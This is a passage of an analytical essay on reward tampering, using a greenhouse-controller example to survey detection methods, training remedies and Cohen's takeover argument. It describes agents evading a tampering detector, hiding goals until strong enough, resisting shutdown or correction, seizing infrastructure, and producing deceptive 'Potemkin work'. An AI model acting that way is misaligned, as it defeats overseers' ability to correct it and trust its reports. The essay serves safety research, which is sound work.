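The prediction was right, and the effect was large. Agents trained on the task reward alone, with different random seeds, had an average success rate of 0.286, so having built-in needs that the agent could reset seems to have been worse than having no built-in needs. Metoyer calls resetting the needs input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the agents with needs altered the levels that the reward function takes as input.

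The evidence that the agents were pursuing the reset is weaker. Metoyer decided in advance to call the behaviour "wireheading-like" if success fell clearly below that of the task-only agents and the typical agent used the reset more than once per episode near the end of training. The agents easily met the second condition, with a median of more than 45 uses per episode. But failed episodes are long, and the agents used the reset on only 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Metoyer acknowledges that the second condition is weak and relies on the fall in success instead.

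Even by their own reward, the agents could have done better by using the reset once to collect the 0.64 and then opening the door to collect the task reward as well. Most never learned to do this. A likely reason is that the reset removed the guidance the needs had provided. In the reward the search had found, three of the four needs never grow back within an episode, so after a reset the agent earns no intrinsic reward for picking up the key or opening the door. The agents' behaviour late in training was still close to random.

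On this reading, the reset did more to stop the agents from learning the task than to give them a new goal. They used it more often than chance early in training, so it probably attracted them at first. Comparing them with the agents in the other column can't show whether they gained a new goal, because those agents had learned the task and had little reason to try useless actions. A fairer comparison would be with agents that also failed to learn the task but whose reset action did nothing.

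## Designs that weaken the incentive to tamper

An agent can compute a goal from a model of the world or score plans with its current evaluator, but both designs work only if the designer can write the goal down and find it in the model. Designers who can't do this have other options.

### Changing how the agent learns its goal

Suppose the gardener inspects the bed each day and sends the controller a score of 1 or 0 down a wire. The gardener may be growing lettuces, which need moist soil, or cacti, which need dry soil. The controller assigns a probability of 0.8 to lettuces. It can also jam the wire so that it always receives a 1.

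Everitt and Hutter show that treating the score as evidence of what the gardener wants, rather than as the thing to maximise, does not by itself weaken the incentive to tamper. They call this approach value reinforcement learning. If the controller jams the wire and leaves the bed dry, it receives a 1, concludes that the gardener grows cacti, and counts the day as a success. Jamming therefore scores 1, while watering scores only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. An ordinary reward maximiser would calculate the same values.

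Their remedy is a constraint on the agent's actions, which compares two predictions about any state *s* that an action might lead to:

- B(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the score *r* will arrive, given what the agent knows about the wire.
- C(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the gardener's true utility function gives *s* the score *r*.

The agent may take an action only if the two predictions match for every score and every state that could follow. When the wire works and the bed is dry, both give a score of 1 a probability of 0.2. When the wire is jammed, B rises to 1 but C stays at 0.2, so the constraint rules out jamming. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any permitted action is

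V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × C(*u*) × *u*(*s*), summed over states *s* and possible utility functions *u*.

This formula doesn't include the score the agent receives, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The controller waters the bed, and it can still use the score to learn whether the gardener wants moist soil.

The main advantage is that the designer does not have to list the ways of tampering. But the designer does have to make the two predictions match whenever the channel works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from the agent's reward predictions in a few states that the designer knows to be free of tampering. In their small simulation, with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state that inflated its reward, while the constrained agent could usually choose only among states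 that did not falsify the reward.

The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Read literally, the constraint is also too strict for a real greenhouse. If watering has a one in a million chance of splashing the wire and shorting it, the predictions differ in one possible outcome and the constraint forbids watering. Everitt and Hutter ask whether a looser constraint that holds only on average would work. The constraint's effect also depends on the list of possible utility functions. If the only one on it were "whatever score arrives", the two predictions would always match and the constraint would permit jamming.

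*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes the training procedure instead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, and only that rating changes its parameters. The person rates how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to favour highly rated actions and never plans ahead.

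Suppose the gardener rates watering 1 and jamming 0, and that jamming adds 5 to whatever rating arrives. The controller currently jams the wire one time in ten. In ordinary training, jamming brings a rating of 5 and watering brings 1, so the controller learns to jam more. With decoupled approval, the extra 5 arrives a tenth of the time whichever action the gardener is rating. Watering averages 1.5 and jamming 0.5, so training still favours watering by 1, the same margin as without jamming.

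This assumes that tampering inflates every rating equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Suppose jamming added 5 only to ratings of jamming. Its average rating would then be 5 times the share of steps on which the controller jams. At one step in ten that is 0.5, still below the rating for watering, but above one in five jamming would be rated higher than watering and training would make it more common. So decoupling could keep this kind of tampering rare but could not reverse it once it was common. The gardener also has to rate actions accurately without seeing them carried out.

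The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), where no reward reaches the agent by a protected route. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large one worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

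| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards, which it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline, because that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably knocked them by accident. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 18 per cent to that same 6 per cent. The largest fall came from replacing rewards with approval and removing the agent's reason to plan ahead. Agents that learned from ordinary approval collected apples until their route took them past a block, and then picked it up. The figures are averages of only two training runs per method.

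### Making hidden facts readable

A network that predicts sensor readings well may contain more information about the greenhouse than its owner has. Suppose a company trains one to predict the probe's readings from video and the controller's planned actions. To predict the reading when metal touches the contacts, the network has to represent the metal, and it may well represent the soil too. The company then trains it to answer "Is the soil moist?", scoring each answer by whether the gardener agrees.

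Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty with this in a 2021 report and named it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network might learn to report what it has worked out about the soil, or what a person would conclude from the probe and the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives their name for the first outcome as a "direct translator" and for the second as a "human simulator". Both answer every training question correctly as long as the gardener does. If the controller lays the strip where the camera can't see it, the translator answers "dry" and the simulator answers "moist".

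Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if the person scoring the answers makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that scoring is a simulator, because an honest answer loses marks whenever the person is wrong. They also prove that if the person makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a simulator or an honest system.

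The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee for methods that do not favour one optimal system over another. It does not show how often such training would produce a simulator, and it does not rule out methods that inspect the network's internals.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of text examples for testing such methods.

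| Dataset | Fact to establish | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a program has run | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description | 25,000 in each of eight versions |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will meet its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and an analysis of transactions | 3,825 |
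| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten text should have if it does | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its test results | 113,560 |

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the fact, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes all falsely indicate success. In one vault example, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other lines of code fake the shine and the description. In the untrusted part, a detection method has access to the measurements but not the facts. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

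The most successful method relies on failed tampering. If an agent fakes two measurements and misses the third, the disagreement shows that something odd has happened. Researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements. They then train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and hope that it also recognises cases where every measurement was faked. In 2023 this method scored about 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories. On function correctness, no method did significantly better than the simplest ones. That dataset has no failed tampering to learn from, and its fakes are wrong programs that happen to pass every test.

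Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, scored 0.985 and 0.961 with the same method on the first two datasets. They suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. Their own method trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but disagree confidently on some untrusted ones, so that one may learn the fact and the other the measurements. It came within 0.01 of the best score on the vault without using the untrusted measurements. A method like this might still work on an agent skilful enough to leave no failed attempts behind.

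These models were tiny by current standards, and the datasets are artificial. More recent work has mostly tried to read other hidden facts:

- Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual internal activity in models that misbehave under certain conditions. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.
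- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.98 for detecting backdoors, behaviour that someone has trained into a language model to appear only on a trigger.
- *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a test that looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. It found a recognition signal in models trained to conceal knowledge, and the signal disappeared when the knowledge had really been removed.

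The backdoor result is impressive, but a person planted the backdoor, and tampering that an agent discovers for itself may look quite different inside the model. The lie detector seems closer to what the greenhouse needs, since it targets information that the model has but does not report.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. After training, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. This works only if the model extends the pattern to an evaluator better than any it encountered in training.

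A reliable detector would be most valuable in training. The post accompanying *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* argues that if developers could robustly find out whether an AI knows of tampering, they could train it not to tamper. But a detector that works at first may fail once an agent is trained against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that fired in 98 per cent of a tampering agent's episodes, then penalised a new agent whenever it fired. The new agent learned to shift each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* tested its methods only on fixed examples, with no agent trying to get past them. Until a detector has been shown to work against an agent trained on its penalties, developers would do better to keep it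 out of the reward and use it to decide whether to release a system.

### Limiting the planner

A designer can also leave the feedback unchanged and restrict what the agent does with it. Cohen's argument that an advanced agent will intervene in its feedback depends on several assumptions, and each of these restrictions makes one of them false.

A short horizon breaks the assumption that the agent loses little by testing its hypotheses. If the gains from a test take 32 days to make up for its losses, a controller that considers only the next week will keep watering. But a short horizon offers no protection if the controller can water and bridge the contacts on the same day, or if tampering brings an immediate gain, as it does when the goal is a "moist" reading.

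Imitation violates the assumption that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty. An imitator learns to predict what a demonstrator would do, and has no score to raise. In principle, it could still tamper with its training data. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent could fix the blocks in place to make the demonstrator's recorded actions easier to copy, although their imitator ignored the blocks. An imitator will also copy any tampering its demonstrators do, and is unlikely to outperform them. If developers then train an imitator with rewards, as they do with language models, the incentive to tamper returns.

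Quantilization is a compromise between imitating and maximising. The agent starts from a model of how people act, ranks the actions by its own goal, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, with each action weighted by how often people take it. This too violates the planning assumption, because a rational planner would take the best action every time. If people take an action with probability *P*, a quantilizer takes it with probability at most *P*/*q*. Suppose one gardener in 10,000 would bridge the contacts. A controller that samples from the top 1 per cent would bridge them at most 1 per cent of the time, even if bridging scores highest.

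That is a large improvement on a maximiser, but the risk accumulates over repeated choices. A controller that chose independently each day at the 1 per cent limit would have a 97 per cent chance of bridging the contacts at least once in a year. A larger *q* lowers the risk and makes the controller more like an average gardener. The bound also gives little protection if people themselves often tamper.

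A pessimistic agent judges an action by its worst result among the hypotheses it takes seriously, whereas a rational planner would average over them. For the controller that is unsure whether its score follows the soil or the reading, the worst result is 0.9 for watering and 0.1 for bridging, so it prefers watering. Doing both at once also has a worst result of 0.9, no better than watering alone. Testing for a day never looks worthwhile to this controller, however long its future, because it always considers the case in which the test wastes a day. The protection lasts only while the controller takes the soil hypothesis seriously, and an accident that bridged the contacts could refute that hypothesis. An agent can also be too pessimistic. If it takes every imaginable disaster seriously, it may refuse to do anything.

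Physical isolation breaks the assumption that the agent can get control of its feedback. It limits the agent's ability to tamper but leaves the incentive in place. Kumar and colleagues note that many robots already work in a separate space from the machines that calculate their rewards. They add that learning only from data collected beforehand has a similar effect. However, they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which lets the agent influence its later feedback. Isolation is hardest when the task itself involves the feedback channel. For example, an assistant's job is to talk to the person who rates it, so it cannot avoid influencing that person.

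### Adding independent sensors

Faking a "moist" reading takes more effort when there is a second probe. Suppose the controller's goal is for every probe to read "moist", success scores 1, and the effort of using each strip of metal subtracts 0.06 from its score. With one probe, bridging scores 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, which beats the 0.9 for watering. With two, bridging scores 0.88, so the controller waters.

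The controller still has an incentive to tamper, though. Suppose it can water only once a day, and both probes still read "dry" afterwards. Bridging both would then score 0.88, while doing nothing would score 0. The controller's best plan is to water first and tamper if that fails, which scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.988 on average. Tampering as a fallback would lower the score only if there were at least 17 probes, or 34 if the controller found a way to lay strips with half the effort.

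Extra sensors are more useful as a source of evidence. If a controller bridges two probes while the soil is dry, and each strip has a 3 per cent chance of failing to conduct, the probes will disagree about 6 per cent of the time. Over 30 such days, the gardener has about an 83 per cent chance of seeing at least one disagreement, and detection methods that learn from failed tampering depend on cases like these. But the readings have to stay independent until they reach the evaluator. If both are stored in one file, the controller can edit that file without touching either probe.

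The remedies suit different agents. Some change what an agent gains by tampering, while others only make tampering harder, rarer or easier to notice.

| Kind of agent | Remedies that change what it gains | Remedies that obstruct or reveal tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is a sensor reading | Compute the goal from a model of the world | Isolation, extra sensors, quantilization |
| It maximises the reward it will receive | Score plans with the present reward function | Isolation, extra sensors, quantilization |
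| It is still learning its goal from feedback | The constraint in value reinforcement learning, decoupled approval, pessimism | Isolation, extra sensors, a short horizon |
| Its goal may match the wrong part of its model | Elicit latent knowledge to find the right part | Tampering detection, extra sensors |
| It scores its own later beliefs | Score the predicted state of the world at the time of choosing | Records that it cannot edit |
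| It is a frozen network that rewards shaped | Decoupled approval or imitation, before training ends | Tampering detection, isolation, extra sensors |

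## How the danger differs between the two kinds of agent

If every safeguard fails and the greenhouse controller bridges its probe, the gardener loses some lettuces. A far more capable agent with the same kind of goal might do much more damage or nothing further, depending on what it still has to gain once it controls the reading.

### Keeping a false reading

Suppose the gardener permanently shuts down any controller found to have bridged its probe. A controller that pursues "moist" readings gets one every day while the strip stays in place, and none after a shutdown. If it waters instead, it averages 0.9 a day and the gardener leaves it running. Bridging is the better plan only if the chance of the gardener finding out is low enough, and that threshold depends on how many days the controller cares about.

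| How far ahead the controller looks | Bridging beats watering if the daily chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| A week | About 1 in 38 |
| A year | About 1 in 1,700 |
| A century | About 1 in 170,000 |

The controller with the longest horizon behaves best at first, watering the bed until it finds a way to hide the strip or keep the gardener out. But it also gains the most from extra security. Over a century, cutting the daily chance of discovery from one in a million to one in ten million adds about 590 "moist" readings, and another tenfold cut adds about 60.

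Cohen argues that an agent that controls its own reading would keep acting, because it could still improve its chance of keeping that control. In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the interviewers suggests that an agent could settle for sealing off its surroundings and showing pieces of paper to its camera. Cohen replies, "But what if a comet comes?" An agent that can raise its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so, because its goal doesn't penalize effort. If failure would lose it the whole million years, that improvement adds about eleven months of expected reward.

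On this argument, the agent always has a use for more energy and equipment, and people need some of the same energy to grow food. People can also switch the agent off. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, suggests that stable wireheading could require control of all existing infrastructure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

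An agent with this incentive may still be unable to act on it, and Cohen's fifth and sixth assumptions concern this ability. The fifth is that if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument ruling out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. The relevant achievement is taking over the infrastructure people would need to stop the agent. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible. In this case, the agent would be competing with people for control of resources.

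In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a 15 per cent chance that the fifth assumption fails for at least 10 per cent of very advanced agents, and a 5 per cent chance that the sixth fails for at least 1 per cent of them. The sixth is nearly true by definition, because the essay is about AI capable enough to take over the world. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to threaten human survival, except by helping to build something more advanced.

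The fifth assumption has weaker support, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is poor evidence that an agent could do it. Cohen also describes a design that might avoid this assumption. It seals the agent in with a human operator for each episode, and tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal. He expects few developers to go to this trouble unless the law requires it or they are trying to avoid one of his assumptions.

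Cohen thinks an ordinary off switch would help less, because a capable agent could start a second program to protect the reward channel before anyone noticed a problem. That program would keep running after people turned the agent off.

### Would it be easier to edit its own memory?

One interviewer objects that an agent able to build a comet defence could more easily change its own code. Cohen's answer depends on which signal the agent pursues. An agent that pursues the number its camera sees gains nothing by editing its memory, because the edit doesn't change that number. An agent that pursues the value in a memory cell can set the cell to the maximum immediately, but it predicts that people would shut the computer down the next day, so it also has to secure the computer.

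The agent might instead erase its records of low rewards, or edit its forecasts to show that it is certain to survive. An agent that judges these edits by its present model has no reason to make either one. But an agent that scores its own later beliefs, like the controller that falsifies its log, could make itself certain of success and then have nothing left to do.

### An agent bent on survival

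Ring and Orseau studied agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite, so an agent can in effect die. They define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise, and argue that a reward agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like it. While its code is intact, the reward agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so an optimal reward agent receives less than 1 only if something has replaced its code. The two agents therefore score 1 at the same steps, and since they look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

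The argument depends on two special conditions. Only a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0, can replace the original code. The agent's observations must also have room for all the true information alongside the false reward, so that faking the reward doesn't blind the agent to threats. The result covers an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way.

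An agent that tries to survive need not conquer anyone. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments the survival agent would stop exploring because it suspects that a certain action would delete its code. An agent that faced no threats could leave everyone alone. The result supports Cohen's claim that an agent with a secure reward still has something to protect, but how the agent would protect it depends on its surroundings.

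The goal-seeking agent, which receives no reward, has to fake its observations if it uses the box to pass its test, but it may need true observations to stay safe. It might first reach a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly, unless that was more dangerous. An agent without a reward signal therefore still has an interest in its own safety, but tampering has a greater downside for it than for the reward-seeking agent.

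### The case for harmlessness

The opposite view is often called the Lebowski theorem. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* traces it to a tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach said, tongue in cheek, that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function".

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that tries to state the argument as charitably as possible, describes an AI that counts smiles through cameras. The AI could turn the solar system into tiny smiley faces, but showing the cameras pictures of smiley faces or raising the counter directly would be faster and less risky. The same reasoning applies to any other catastrophe in which an AI pursues its goal at human expense, so the AI would probably take the harmless shortcut.

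The usual reply is that a capable AI would understand that the counter is not its real goal and leave it alone. According to the post, this reply makes alignment look both easy and hard, because if developers can reliably give a machine the real goal of winning at chess, they should also be able to give it the goal of avoiding disasters. This is a fair objection to assuming that capable agents automatically have world-state goals. It doesn't affect Cohen's argument, because Cohen accepts that the agent takes the shortcut and asks what it does next.

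One commenter on the post says that an AI that hacks its reward directly will be switched off within days, while one that builds another AI to maximise its reward could keep that reward at the maximum "until the sun burns out". *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that a wireheading AI might do best by surviving for a long time or running many copies of itself at high speed.

Another commenter asks whether words like "bother" assume a lazy AI. They do. Suppose the century-long controller's objective penalizes each tenfold cut in the chance of discovery as much as the loss of 100 readings. The controller would make the cut that gains 590 readings but not the one that gains 60, so it would stop far short of taking over the world. Cohen says it is unclear how to build this kind of reluctance into an agent. A designer can easily add a penalty for the agent's own actions, but the penalty would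 also have to cover the work that the agent gets other machines to do.

So the harmlessness view is plausible for agents that take effort into account or look only a short way ahead. Evidence from existing systems fits it fairly well. Metoyer's agents mostly failed at their task, and the cheating that METR described in o3 was confined to its tasks and their scoring. But none of these systems had much chance of taking control of anything larger, so we can't infer from them what a more capable agent would do.

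A useless agent can also do harm if people believe its reports. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns of "Potemkin work", which looks good to whoever checks it but is poor. The paper says this will probably damage safety research more than capabilities work, because safety research is harder to check. Developers could then rely on false assurances while building more powerful systems. This danger is nearer than the one Cohen describes and doesn't require an agent to take over anything.

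### When the goal is the soil

A controller whose goal is moist soil protects its probe while it needs the readings, and may try to stop anyone from unplugging it. This is a problem if moist soil is the wrong goal, for example because the gardener has switched from lettuces to cacti.

Suppose either kind of controller can try to take control of the greenhouse. If the attempt fails, the gardener shuts the controller down, its probe gives no more readings, and the unwatered soil has a 0.1 chance of being moist each day. If the attempt succeeds, the controller that pursues readings gets a "moist" reading every day, and the controller that pursues moist soil can water a second time whenever the first watering fails.

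| Goal | What the gardener does | Daily score for obeying | If a bid fails | If it succeeds | Chance of success that makes a bid worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moist" reading | Asks for moist soil | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Above 90% |
| "Moist" reading | Supplies a false "moist" reading on 999 days in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 | Above 99.9% |
| Moist soil | Asks for moist soil | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | Above about 90% |
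| Moist soil | Asks for dry soil | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | Any chance at all |

The controller whose goal is moist soil in a cactus bed loses nothing by resisting, because the soil will be equally dry whether it obeys or resists and fails.

Even a controller with the right goal may gain from taking control, if that brings more water. Cohen says in the interview that an agent that correctly aims to improve the world might likewise seek power to make sure everything goes well. This would be less alarming if the goal were right. Some goals also give the agent a reason not to seek power. If its goal is for a certain person to be satisfied, and that person would hate to see it take over, taking over would defeat the goal.

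*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* generalises the point, arguing that self-preservation and control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents in general, not just those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. Others, notably Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, dispute how far formal results support such claims. In the greenhouse, the incentive comes from two particular facts, that more water helps and that the gardener may want something else.

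Parts of an agent may also have goals of their own. *Superintelligence and wireheading* suggests that even an agent with a utility function over states of the world may wirehead if pieces of its algorithm become much more capable while the agent as a whole does not. Suppose the controller contains a component that is scored on how well it predicts the probe's readings. If that component learned to plan, it might favour bridging the probe, because a bridged probe's readings are easy to predict.

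### What each agent wants from people

An agent that pursues a reading may be easy to satisfy. The gardener could stand a spare probe in a glass of water, let the controller read that one, and use another to check the bed. Redwood Research proposes something similar, giving AIs that seek reward most of that reward as long as they appear to cooperate. In the greenhouse, the controller would then need a 99.9 per cent chance of success, rather than 90 per cent, to justify a bid for control. A capable enough agent could still have a better chance than that, and Redwood Research does not regard the proposal as a lasting solution. Satisfying the controller this way might also leave it with no reason to water. Adversaries could also secure an agent's cooperation as easily as its developers can.

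The gardener has no such easy way to meet the goal of the controller designed to keep the soil moist in a cactus bed, because the soil in that bed must actually be moist.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how they treat copies of themselves. A copy that seeks only its own reward has reason to report another copy's misconduct if it is rewarded for doing so. Copies that all pursue moist soil have reason to protect one another, because the soil is equally moist whichever copy waters it. Cohen doubts that reward-seekers would remain useful as guards, because a much more advanced agent could offer them all maximum reward forever not to interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse.

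### How soon people would notice

In its earlier essay on such motives, Redwood Research argues that an AI that wants reward in the current episode will probably reveal itself early, since that episode is its only chance. Developers could try an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But the AI may not believe the offer. If developers train away whatever such tests reveal, they may get an AI that has only learned to distrust them, or one with longer-term aims.

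An agent with a long-term goal that conflicts with people's wishes has reason to wait before acting on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such an agent would do best to hide its goal and appear aligned while it is weaker than people. It might act sooner if it learned that a new version was about to replace it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues think tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planners. This also applies to agents that pursue readings. The controller with a century ahead of it waters the bed for as long as the gardener might find the strip. Whether people can detect the danger early therefore depends more on the agent having a short horizon than on whether it pursues the reading or the fact.

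Adding sensors makes it harder for an agent to fake readings, and may expose one that does. An agent whose goal is moist soil will welcome another probe in the bed, but the probe won't correct a mistaken goal and may help the agent pursue it. If the agent's goal conflicts with the gardener's, the agent has reason to disable a camera that lets the gardener watch it.

A short horizon makes either agent less likely to seek control, because gaining control takes time. Redwood Research considers a takeover unlikely if an AI expects its reward after one small task, but much more plausible if it treats its whole deployment as a single episode. A short horizon still permits quick tampering, and it can make an agent with a world-state goal careless about the future. A controller whose only goal is moist soil tonight might flood the bed and rot the roots.

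Removing the reward signal does not by itself make a controller that pursues "moist" readings less dangerous. If its goal is moist soil instead, and the gardener wants moist soil, most of the danger disappears. If the gardener wants something else, the main danger is that the controller will interfere with the gardener's attempts to correct it, rather than with the probe. A controller with a long horizon may then have more reason to resist correction than one that pursued only the reading.
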